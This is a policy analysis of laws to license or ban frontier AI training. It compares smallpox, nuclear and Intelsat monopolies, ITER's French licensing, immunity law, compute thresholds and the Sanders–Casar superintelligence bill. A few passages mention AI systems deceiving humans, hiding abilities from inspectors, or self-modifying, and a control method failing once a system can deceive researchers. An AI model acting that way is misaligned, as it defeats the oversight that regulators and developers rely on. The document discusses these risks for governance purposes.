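Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977, in Somalia. The following year, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died after catching the virus in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already urging laboratories to destroy their stocks or transfer them to a few secure sites. By 1984 only two known collections remained, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia.

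The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, has repeatedly authorised those two laboratories to keep the virus temporarily. The arrangement depends on these decisions, and no treaty names the laboratories. In 1996 the Assembly recommended that they destroy their stocks in June 1999. It postponed that date to 2002 and then dropped the deadline so that research could continue. A WHO committee reviews proposed experiments. Although it was meant to be temporary, this monopoly has lasted longer than Intelsat's monopoly and the American government's monopoly on fissile material.

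American criminal law supports the arrangement. Under 18 U.S.C. 175c, enacted in 2004, anyone who knowingly produces, possesses or uses the smallpox virus faces at least 25 years in prison. The section exempts conduct "by, or under the authority of" the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the Atlanta laboratory. It is only a few lines long and has no application procedure, public-interest test or appeal. It is probably the closest thing in American law to a ban that exempts one body.

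But the Secretary could authorise a second American laboratory without a vote in Congress. Section 175c does not mention the WHO, so the limit to one site lasts only as long as the government respects the Assembly's decisions. The ban itself does not depend on WHO membership, and possessing the virus without authority remained a crime after President Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO in January 2025. For AI, Congress could pass a similarly simple ban but define the International Developer in the statute instead of letting an official decide whom to authorise.

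Section 175c also sets a threshold. It covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any derivative of the main strain that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence with smallpox. Some scientists worried that this would include harmless relatives, such as the virus used in the vaccine. In 2008 Justice Department lawyers interpreted the section more narrowly. The WHO recommends that laboratories other than the two repositories hold no more than 20% of the smallpox genome. A laboratory with half the genome, in fragments that cannot cause disease, could therefore exceed the WHO's limit without clearly committing a crime under section 175c. A similar gap could arise between a treaty's compute threshold and a national one.

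The monopoly has also had serious failures. In 2014 a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington, and two of them tested positive for live virus. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, has said that the Soviet Union turned smallpox into a weapon while it was one of the two authorised holders. Restricting who could hold the virus did little to protect other countries from the authorised holders themselves. Enforcing an exclusive training licence would require inspecting the licensee as well as searching for illegal competitors.

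### What held the monopolies together

The monopolies relied on different combinations of scarcity, secrecy, cost and fear. How much outsiders wanted to enter the field also mattered.

| | Fissile material | International satellites | Smallpox virus | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scarcity | High at first, but uranium proved widespread | Few countries had rockets | Two known collections; DNA synthesis now weakens this | Advanced chips are scarce; trained models are easy to copy |
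| Secrecy | Strict, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Limited; members shared technology | Limited; scientists published the genome | Companies guard their best weights; many methods are public |
| Cost | Very high | High, then lower | Low | Very high at the frontier, but falling for any given capability |
| Shared fear | Strong, though rivals also feared each other | None | Strong | Disputed |
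| Commercial demand | Uncertain in 1946, stronger by 1954 | Large | Almost none | Very large |

Scarcity is the factor most clearly present in frontier training. Belfield calculates that each specialised good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. That would make the supply of new chips easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. He adds that his case for such control would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites.

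Chips are also harder to take over than plutonium was. The Manhattan Project had already produced nearly all the country's fissile material, so Congress could claim ownership of it without disrupting an existing industry. Private companies own most AI chips and use them for many things besides frontier training. A legislature that copied section 5 of the 1946 Act would have to pay for a huge number of chips and then decide what to do with the other work running on them. Restricting training looks more practical, but it requires continuing checks on privately owned machines.

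Secrecy failed in the nuclear case despite severe penalties. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise raw materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later. Zaidi and Dafoe consider AI knowledge more international and more public than nuclear knowledge was. An AI monopoly could protect the weights of its own models, but outsiders would still know how to train other models.

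Cost helped to protect Intelsat from competitors until technology and financing improved. It would probably also become a weaker barrier below the AI frontier as computing gets cheaper. The problem is even sharper with smallpox. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, so destroying the last vials of smallpox would no longer guarantee that nobody could recreate it.

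The smallpox arrangement seems to have lasted mainly because governments feared the virus, and partly because there was no legitimate market for it. Governments also feared the atomic bomb, but the international plan failed because they saw the bomb as an advantage over rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe think the dangers of AI are harder to recognise than those of nuclear weapons, whose effects the world had already seen at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They also see no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops adding strategic value, whereas a country gains less from additional warheads once it has enough to retaliate after any attack.

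Frontier training therefore looks least like the smallpox monopoly, which has lasted longest. It needs scarce equipment, as the early nuclear industry did, and many people want its products, as they wanted satellite links. Smallpox is good evidence that governments can maintain a ban for decades when almost nobody wants the forbidden thing, but we can infer little from it about a ban on something that companies expect to be extremely profitable.

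### What writers on AI have drawn from Intelsat and Baruch

Forethought, a research organisation, presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Two parts of its history seem especially useful to Forethought's argument. First, the founders reached interim agreements only two years after the American statute, partly because there were few of them and they postponed their hardest disputes. Second, the project influenced which technology came first. The United States pushed for satellites in fixed positions above the Earth, which could serve poorer countries with simpler ground stations, rather than the lower-orbit system that AT&T was developing. An AI consortium might similarly favour safer kinds of AI.

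Another Forethought essay, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, proposes a project modelled largely on Intelsat. It attributes most of the benefit to a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The author is not confident in every detail and offers a concrete plan partly so that others can criticise it.

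A reader commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objects that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The Forethought report leaves the spread of dangerous technology mostly to future work, though it suggests giving full technical access only to a few founding members. That would reduce the number of possible leaks, but countries with limited access would have more reason to start their own projects.

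The comparison is also weak because Intelsat could achieve its main goal, global coverage, while Intersputnik and military satellites operated alongside it. A training monopoly meant to prevent dangerous systems could fail because of a single competitor. Intelsat is therefore much better evidence that allies can run a joint project than that they can exclude competitors.

Accounts of the Baruch Plan offer gloomier lessons. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and recommends designing agreements that make doing so politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. His example of partial enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Governments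 could accept it, but by 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Advocates of an AI monopoly can reasonably reply that partial measures would not be enough if even one uncontrolled training run could cause a catastrophe.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution against drawing too much from the failure of the 1946 negotiations, since this is one case and a single large shock might have changed the outcome. They find the negotiations themselves more informative. A government with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up, which would have seemed naive a few years earlier. But support for international control was fragile, and some of it was cynical. They also think so much worked against an agreement in 1946 that it would probably have failed anyway, which makes it hard to blame the failure on the proposal to give one international body a monopoly.

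## Can a national regulator license and discipline an international organisation?

Bernard Baruch wanted national atomic agencies to be subordinate to the international authority. A single-licensee law instead makes a national regulator supervise the international developer. Governments usually give the international organisations they create immunity from lawsuits, searches and taxes, so that no member can take control through its own courts or police. A regulator might therefore be unable to inspect its only licensee's data centre, collect a fine from it or prosecute its director.

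### American immunity law

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 covers an organisation if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an Act of Congress and the president designates it by executive order, according to the U.S. Code. The president can designate an organisation early in its life, as President Trump did in January 2026 with the Board of Peace, the body behind his plan for Gaza, through *Executive Order 14375* (2026).

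The U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* makes a designated organisation's property immune from search and confiscation, and its archives inviolable. These protections would be the most serious obstacles for an AI regulator, which would want to examine the chips and read the training logs. The organisation can waive its immunity from search, but only expressly. It also has the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government.

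The Supreme Court decided what "the same" means in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). The International Finance Corporation, an affiliate of the World Bank, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued, claiming that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. The corporation claimed the almost absolute immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Court held, by seven votes to one, that the corporation has only the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Lower courts later dismissed the case because it concerned conduct in India.

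A court would probably treat frontier training as commercial today, since private companies do it for profit. Under a single-licensee law, no private company could lawfully do it, so the developer might argue that training had become an act of government.

*Jam* would help people harmed by the developer more than it would help the regulator. The Court cited immunity from search as an example of an immunity that Congress had made absolute, so inspectors would still need a waiver. Criminal liability is unsettled. In *Türkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the statute on foreign governments' immunity does not apply to prosecutions, but it did not decide whether another immunity might apply.

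The president can limit an organisation's immunities or revoke its designation at any time. This power would be a poor basis for supervising an AI developer, because a later president could restore whatever an earlier one withheld. Ronald Reagan designated INTERPOL, the international police organisation, in 1983 without giving it immunity from search, and Barack Obama added that immunity in 2009. The *Jam* opinion notes that an organisation's charter can set a level of immunity different from the Act's. The developer's founding treaty should therefore contain the waiver, and Congress could make it a condition of eligibility for the licence.

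### ITER's French licence

The best evidence that a national regulator can supervise an international organisation comes from ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Grammatico-Vidal explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that an international organisation's immunities are absolute unless it expressly gives them up. French safety law could bind ITER only if ITER's founders agreed.

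Article 14 of the Official Journal's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, workers' health and several related subjects. Article 12 adds that ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but this rule is subject to Article 14, so a French safety order does not count as improper interference. The ITER Organization's *Status of Organization* calls the clause on French law "unique" among the treaty's otherwise standard provisions.

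A separate agreement with France bars entry to the site without ITER's consent. But it allows the two sides to add protocols on inspections, and they adopted one for labour inspectors in 2010, according to the ITER Organization. An AI treaty should settle inspectors' access before training begins, because the regulator would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

The French government authorised the ITER reactor by decree on 9 November 2012. A year later the nuclear safety regulator, ASN, set a "hold point", a stage that ITER could not pass without ASN's approval. In March 2020 ITER asked to begin assembling the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the machine. ASN found that the design was not advanced enough.

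In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused to lift the hold point on 1 February, the date ITER had expected, and told ITER to make no changes to the vessel's defective parts that would be hard to reverse. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) reports that ITER still had to show that a concrete slab 120 metres long could carry the finished building in extreme conditions, and that people nearby would be safe from radiation without extra shielding. ASN also wanted more analysis of the welding, because two sections of the vessel had slightly wrong dimensions. ITER could not weld them together until ASN was satisfied.

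Perrier, ITER's own head of safety, wrote that the refusal had not delayed assembly so far. But he did not claim that ITER was immune, and he said its experts were working hard on the answers. ASN inspectors visited the reactor building again that November.

ASN was in a strong position because ITER needed its approval before taking the next step. If ITER had welded the sections anyway, ASN might have found it much harder to penalise it. Outside any exceptions in the agreement with France, a prosecution would require the ITER Council to waive immunity unanimously, so any member could block the waiver. The precedent so far concerns only construction. ITER announced in July 2024 that the facility would not be fully operational until 2039, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*.

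Hold points would suit frontier training if they came early enough. ASN went almost two years without approving the vacuum vessel's assembly, whereas a large training run can finish in a few months. An AI regulator would need to approve the run before it started, and again at fixed amounts of compute or after particular test results. Training would have to stop at each hold point until the regulator replied, so that a dangerous run could not finish while the regulator was still deciding.

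### CERN's safety agreement

CERN, near Geneva, has a looser arrangement. Its largest accelerators cross the border between France and Switzerland, and it had separate safety agreements with the two countries until November 2010, when all three signed a joint agreement on radiation protection. CERN remains responsible for safety under its own rules, while the French and Swiss authorities jointly examine its work and make recommendations.

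CERN's safety arrangement with its two host countries keeps them from imposing different conditions on halves of the same machine. It works when CERN and its hosts want broadly the same level of safety and CERN has good reason to keep their trust. But the arrangement relies on recommendations, and a recommendation would be too weak for an AI developer whose scientists believed that one more month of training would produce a breakthrough.

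### Four ways to supervise an AI developer

A treaty could exempt the international developer from all national law, require it to hold a national licence, as ITER does, give the licence to a company in the host country, or replace national regulators with an international inspectorate.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a training run? | Who is liable for harm? | What if two members' regulators disagree? |
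|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from national law | The developer's director or governing council | The developer, where it has waived immunity or an exception applies | Neither has authority, so their governments argue in the council |
| National licence with waived immunity | The regulator where the run takes place | The developer, as far as the waiver extends | Either can stop a run that needs machines in both countries |
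| National operating company | The regulator where the company operates | The company, and directors who break the law | The developer can move the run to the more permissive country |
| Treaty inspectorate | The inspectorate | Whoever the treaty makes liable | The inspectorate decides for all members |

Exempting the developer would appeal to governments that distrust the host country, but it would leave the developer to supervise itself. The host could still cut off the developer's electricity or expel its staff, though it would probably save such drastic measures for a complete breakdown in relations, which may be too late to stop a particular training run.

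A national licence with waived immunity gives an outside regulator real power to refuse permission. The developer's treaty should go further than ITER's by authorising inspections, fines and court orders in advance, so that members don't have to vote each time. It should also commit members in advance to paying compensation, because a catastrophe caused by AI could cost far more than the developer owns. ITER's treaty requires the organisation to compensate people for damage it is legally liable for, but it does not waive the organisation's immunity from their claims, and members are not liable for what the organisation does. If compensation exceeds the budget and any insurance, ITER's Council must agree unanimously to find more money.

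The weakness of this arrangement is the power it gives the host. If the developer trained in the United States, an American administration could delay a training run for political reasons while claiming to act on safety concerns. ITER's treaty provides for consultation and mediation over disputes, but arbitration only if both sides agree. An AI treaty would need a quick way to challenge the host's decisions, and the run would stay stopped until the challenge was resolved.

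ITER also has to obey the safety laws of only one country. *Executive Order 13451* (Bush, 2007) gives it ordinary immunities in the United States without any comparable condition. If the AI developer had laboratories in several countries, its treaty should require it to follow the law of each country where it trains models.

A company can hold the licence without a waiver of immunity, because it has none. The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble is a company under French law that France, Germany and Britain control through their research bodies. It runs a research reactor under French nuclear regulation. Comsat was also a national company within an international system, but it had private shareholders, which the illustrative redraft would forbid. The redraft would have to let the treaty body's wholly owned company hold the permit.

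An ordinary company could go bankrupt, and its creditors might then try to seize the model weights, so the treaty would have to protect the weights specifically. The company might also own too little to pay large claims, while its immune parent held most of the money. If the developer had a company in each host country, it could respond to one country's refusal by moving the training run to another. The treaty should require any run refused on safety grounds in one country to be suspended everywhere until the regulators have settled the matter.

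A treaty inspectorate would solve that problem by applying the same rules at every site. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* includes such an agency, separate from its joint laboratory. International officials already have strong powers over some companies. Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission can put a nuclear company that breaks the safeguards rules under outside administration for up to four months. An inspectorate for frontier training would have a harder job, because the governments that appointed its leaders would also be funding the developer and hoping for results.

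The voting rules would therefore matter a great deal. ITER's treaty protects the organisation's immunity by requiring a unanimous vote to remove it. An AI treaty should instead let the chief inspector stop a training run alone and require a unanimous vote of the members to restart it.

The ITER arrangement looks best for a single secure site, which Hausenloy and colleagues prefer for MAGIC, because an experienced national agency could start work immediately. The inspectorate looks better for a network of laboratories. The treaty could also require both the national agency and the inspectorate to approve each training run. This would slow the developer down, but no lawful competitor could overtake it.

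### Staff, contractors and data-centre hosts

The developer's staff would have some immunity too. American law protects officers and employees of a designated organisation for acts within their official functions, once the Secretary of State has accepted them. A scientist who stole model weights to sell them would not be protected. But if the director ordered an unlicensed training run, the staff who carried it out could claim that they were acting within their official functions, and the felony provision in the illustrative redraft might not apply to them. The treaty should state that training without a required permit is never an official function.

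Contractors are easier to regulate. Grammatico-Vidal explains that at ITER, employees lent by members count as the organisation's staff and share its immunities, while the employees of outside contractors remain subject to ordinary law. The site is not a separate legal territory, and French law still applies there.

A single-licensee law would have to authorise contractors too, or engineers who helped with a lawful run might be committing a crime. The simplest solution is to let them work under the International Developer's permit while it is valid. If the regulator suspended the permit, every contractor would have to stop or risk prosecution. That could halt a run if the developer depended on outside engineers to keep its machines working, even if it claimed immunity for itself.

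The owner of a rented data centre would need a hardware permit under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, or a compute licence under ControlAI's briefs. The regulator could inspect the premises and order the owner to switch off the power. But American law protects an international organisation's property "wherever located, and by whomsoever held". If the developer installed its own chips in a company's building, inspectors could enter the building but might not be allowed to search the chips. Even if the chips were rented, the weights stored on them would probably belong to the developer. The data-centre permit should require the developer to consent to inspection in writing before its first training run. It should also require power and network meters that the regulator can read without touching the developer's property.

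## Is a licensing ban more flexible than an outright prohibition?

A regulator that can inspect an international developer still has to decide when to let the developer train AI systems. Supporters of an outright prohibition think no official should be able to make that decision for the most powerful systems.

### The case for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Senator Sanders's summary of an earlier bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*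 (2026), quotes the statement with both conditions.

The signatories accept that the ban might end, but they do not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. If Congress makes that judgment by passing a new law, the ban is an outright prohibition. If Congress lets an agency declare that the conditions have been met, the agency has something close to a licensing power.

Sanders and Representative Casar make the case more urgently. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of their press release, Sanders compares AI development to a race towards a cliff, in which a driver has to brake rather than ease off the accelerator. Some people in the industry agree. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself,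 thinks the current path will most probably end in an existential catastrophe.

Supporters of an outright prohibition can argue that a licensing power is useful when some applicants can do the work safely and an official can tell which ones. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, no applicant can honestly meet the conditions, and the regulator could approve one only by mistake or under pressure. On this view, it would be safer not to create the power at all. Supporters can add that any exception makes it harder to persuade other countries to stop.

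This argument is good for superintelligence but much weaker for systems just above a compute threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because companies have already trained and sold many of those. Some people who share the sponsors' fears also doubt the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

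The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants an international halt. In November 2025 members of its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. A related draft, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, seems to let an international body authorise some development beyond its limits, which suggests that even strong advocates of a halt find it hard to write a treaty without exceptions.

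### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda when the new Congress meets, according to The Standard.

The bill permanently bans the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. The sponsors narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill. The earlier definition, in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range"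 of domains. That would probably have banned AGI, which many companies openly hope to build.

The earlier summary also covered systems that developers could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. The sponsors' later press release doesn't mention such systems. That omission matters a great deal if a company can stop just short of superintelligence and add the remaining capabilities later.

Both versions require difficult judgments. A program might exceed the average adult in most domains while remaining worse than the best specialists, and what counts as "most domains" depends on how finely someone divides them. Officials will therefore have some discretion in applying the definition, even though they cannot license superintelligence. A permissive administration could conclude that no system meets the definition yet.

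The pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations is more concrete and would begin at once. According to The Standard, it would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, and from deploying one that was not yet on the market. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model, and companies use it to fix faults as well as to add abilities. If a company discovered during the pause that its model was helping people design a virus, it could block the requests with a filter but apparently could not retrain the model to refuse them. A licensing law could allow that retraining with a permit for safety repairs, while the bill would need an explicit exception.

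The pause ends once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules, so the president would largely control its length. A president could end it early by hiring quickly and approving minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. One who disliked the scheme would have a strong reason to staff the department as fast as possible. Sanders's March bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), gives the executive no such control, because it would halt construction until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from AI.

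After the pause, the Sanders and Casar bill would become a licensing law. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

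The bill therefore bans superintelligence outright, with no official able to permit it, but lets the department permit any number of companies to develop advanced AI below that level. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* has a similar arrangement, but adds a middle tier reserved for an international laboratory.

Neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press coverage mentions an exemption for a research body. The sponsors' release states that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence. Under that wording, MAGIC would break American law by developing it in the United States. For less capable systems, it would presumably need a charter like any other developer.

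Under the bill, the department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere. The sponsors also want coordination with allies and export controls, but nothing in their account suggests that they want governments to develop superintelligence jointly.

Congress could turn the bill into a single-licensee law with a fairly short amendment that divides advanced AI at a second threshold and reserves charters above it for the International Developer. Companies could still apply for charters below that threshold. Congress could also keep the ban on superintelligence, so that even the International Developer would have to return to Congress before attempting it. Supporters of prohibition would find this easier to accept than a licence with no upper limit.

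### How a fixed threshold loosens

Better algorithms can quickly erode a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a law sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP and algorithms then become three times as efficient each year. After three years they are 27 times as efficient, so a developer that stays at the limit can build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP when the law passed. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, algorithms are 216 times as efficient after three years, and the equivalent is about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

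*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, close to the slower case above. But the 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, and small differences in the rate compound quickly.

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | What 10^25 FLOP is then equivalent to |
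|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 1.5 × 10^27 |

A sixfold annual gain lies slightly outside this range, though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later analysis that puts many tests on one scale, gives somewhat higher estimates than earlier work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that many of the past gains depended on training at a large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If this is right, a low threshold such as 10^24 FLOP would go out of date more slowly than a high one, and no single correction factor would suit both.

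To hold the permitted level of capability steady, the state would have to keep lowering the threshold. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10^22 at the faster. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^25 FLOP occupies about 2,900 of these chips for 100 days. Runs at the two lower limits would need about 107 and 13 chips for the same period, and many universities and ordinary businesses own that many. At some point the state would have to choose between supervising a large part of the computer industry and accepting that more people can train capable models.

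The estimate by Ho and colleagues also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, because they measured how well models predict text, which is what models learn in that stage. Developers then improve a model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, or letting it work longer on each answer. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such methods and found that most improved results on the relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

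A company could therefore train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the bill's threshold, and then make improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, so that on certain tasks it matches a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A law that counts only pretraining would miss this gain. Counting fine-tuning as well has a limited effect because fine-tuning uses so little compute, and the compute a model uses to produce each answer is not training. MIRI's separate limit on further training closes part of this gap. Keep the Future Human proposes a limit on the computing speed available to run AI systems, which would address another part.

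A prohibition based on a fixed amount of compute becomes more permissive every year unless the legislature acts, so a company that wants the ban relaxed can lobby against revisions and wait. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill avoids this weakness because it defines superintelligence in terms of what a system can do.

The pause would also hold up better than a fixed limit because the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold annually, if the courts allow an official to do so. With a threefold gain each year, the threshold would be out of date by at most a factor of three before each adjustment. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the bill's requirement for a detailed recommendation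 to Congress within 360 days on permanent federal oversight, which could cover licensing or "adaptive governance". A legislature that refuses to delegate its decisions can still use a deadline like this to make itself review the evidence.

### Four events that would test the law

The table compares a plain prohibition that uses a compute threshold, a single-licensee law like the illustrative redraft, and the Sanders and Casar bill after its pause ends.

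| Event | Plain prohibition | Single-licensee law | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safer training method appears | Congress must amend the law before anyone can use it above the threshold | The regulator can let the international developer use it | The department can approve it for advanced AI, but not for superintelligence |
| Dangerous capability appears below the threshold | Congress must amend the law | Capability tests apply, and the regulator can lower the threshold | Rules on dangerous capabilities apply, and the secretary can adjust the threshold |
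| The international body fails | No effect | Nobody can train until Congress or a successor treaty provides a new licensee | No effect |
| A government wants the ban relaxed | It needs a new law, or must decline to enforce the old one | It needs a new law for a second licensee, but can approve riskier runs by the first | It can issue more charters, but needs a new law to permit superintelligence |

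#### A safer training method

Under a plain prohibition, researchers could test a safer method only on models below the threshold. Even if it worked well there, they could not show that it works on larger models, because nobody may train them. The ban would then prevent researchers from collecting some of the evidence that Congress would want before lifting it. A single-licensee law avoids this problem because the international developer could test the method on gradually larger models, stopping for approval at each stage.

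Supporters of prohibition would reply that the final test is the dangerous one, because a method might control a system at every scale researchers have tried, then fail when the system becomes capable enough to deceive them. This objection is serious for superintelligence, but it does not justify forbidding every smaller step. Licensing therefore has an advantage over prohibition, at least below the level at which a single failure could be irreversible.

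The value of that advantage depends on how slowly Congress would act. The TikTok law went from introduction to the president's signature in seven weeks in 2024, but most technology bills never pass. An amendment to allow a new training method would also have powerful opponents if only an international body could use the method.

#### Danger below the threshold

A regulator can respond faster under a licensing law than under a prohibition, but only if somebody notices the danger. Suppose a small laboratory trains a model with 10^23 FLOP that turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. A plain compute ban does not cover it. The monthly tests in the illustrative redraft begin only at 10^24 FLOP, so they would miss this model too until the regulator lowered that threshold as well.

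The Sanders and Casar bill tries to address this through what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar also told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

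The bill's treatment of a system with one of these characteristics is less clear. Roll Call describes a ban, while Stan writes that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. A literal ban could cover many ordinary products, because even a chatbot that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans. Treating deception as a warning sign would let the department distinguish such a chatbot from a model that hides its abilities from inspectors. But officials would then be making the case-by-case decisions that supporters of a strict prohibition wanted to avoid.

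#### Failure of the international body

A plain prohibition is the most dependable option if the consortium collapses, because it never relied on one. The illustrative redraft also keeps the ban in force, but it leaves a regulator in place with trained staff and application forms, though no licensee. A government that wanted a national project would then only have to persuade Congress to change the eligibility rule, whereas after a plain prohibition it would first have to create the whole licensing system or give up on supervision.

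If the international body succeeds, a licensing law becomes the more flexible option. Countries negotiating the treaty would want to know that the United States could join and host a laboratory. Under a plain prohibition, they would have to rely on a future Congress to create the exception. Congress could reduce that reliance by copying section 8 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so that the ban would give way to a treaty. A prohibition with such a clause would accommodate an international developer almost as readily as a single-licensee law, without giving any agency the power to issue licenses in the meantime.

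#### A government that wants more training

Whether the power to widen a licence without new legislation is used well depends on the government that holds it. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his administration would encourage superintelligence, not rein it in. He was apparently using the word as a new name for AI in general, but the speech leaves little doubt that he would use a discretionary power to widen licences. He also described AI as a race that the United States must win. An administration with that view could soon be applying a licensing law drafted for a cautious regulator.

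The illustrative redraft limits the danger by letting the agency lower the top threshold but allowing only Congress to raise it. A legislature could apply the same rule elsewhere, for example by letting the regulator add safety conditions but not remove those in the statute. The drawback of this one-way flexibility is that a restriction based on a mistake, such as a benchmark that turns out not to measure anything dangerous, would stay in force until Congress corrected it.

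A prohibition does not bind the executive completely either. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times, although Congress had not amended the law. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their American app stores for more than three weeks after the order, because hosting it remained illegal and a promise not to prosecute offers little protection against a later government. A company about to spend billions on a training run would have similar worries. A licence would remove most of them, so an unwise licence could do more damage than a period of weak enforcement.

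Outside the United States, the two designs can differ much less in flexibility. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, in the British Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills like his, from individual members rather than the government, very rarely become law. If it did pass, a government with a secure majority could repeal it quickly; Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction. In such a country, neither a ban nor an exclusive licence would do much to stop a government determined to resume training, unless a treaty deterred repeal.

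## Which enforces better, criminal prohibition or administrative licensing?

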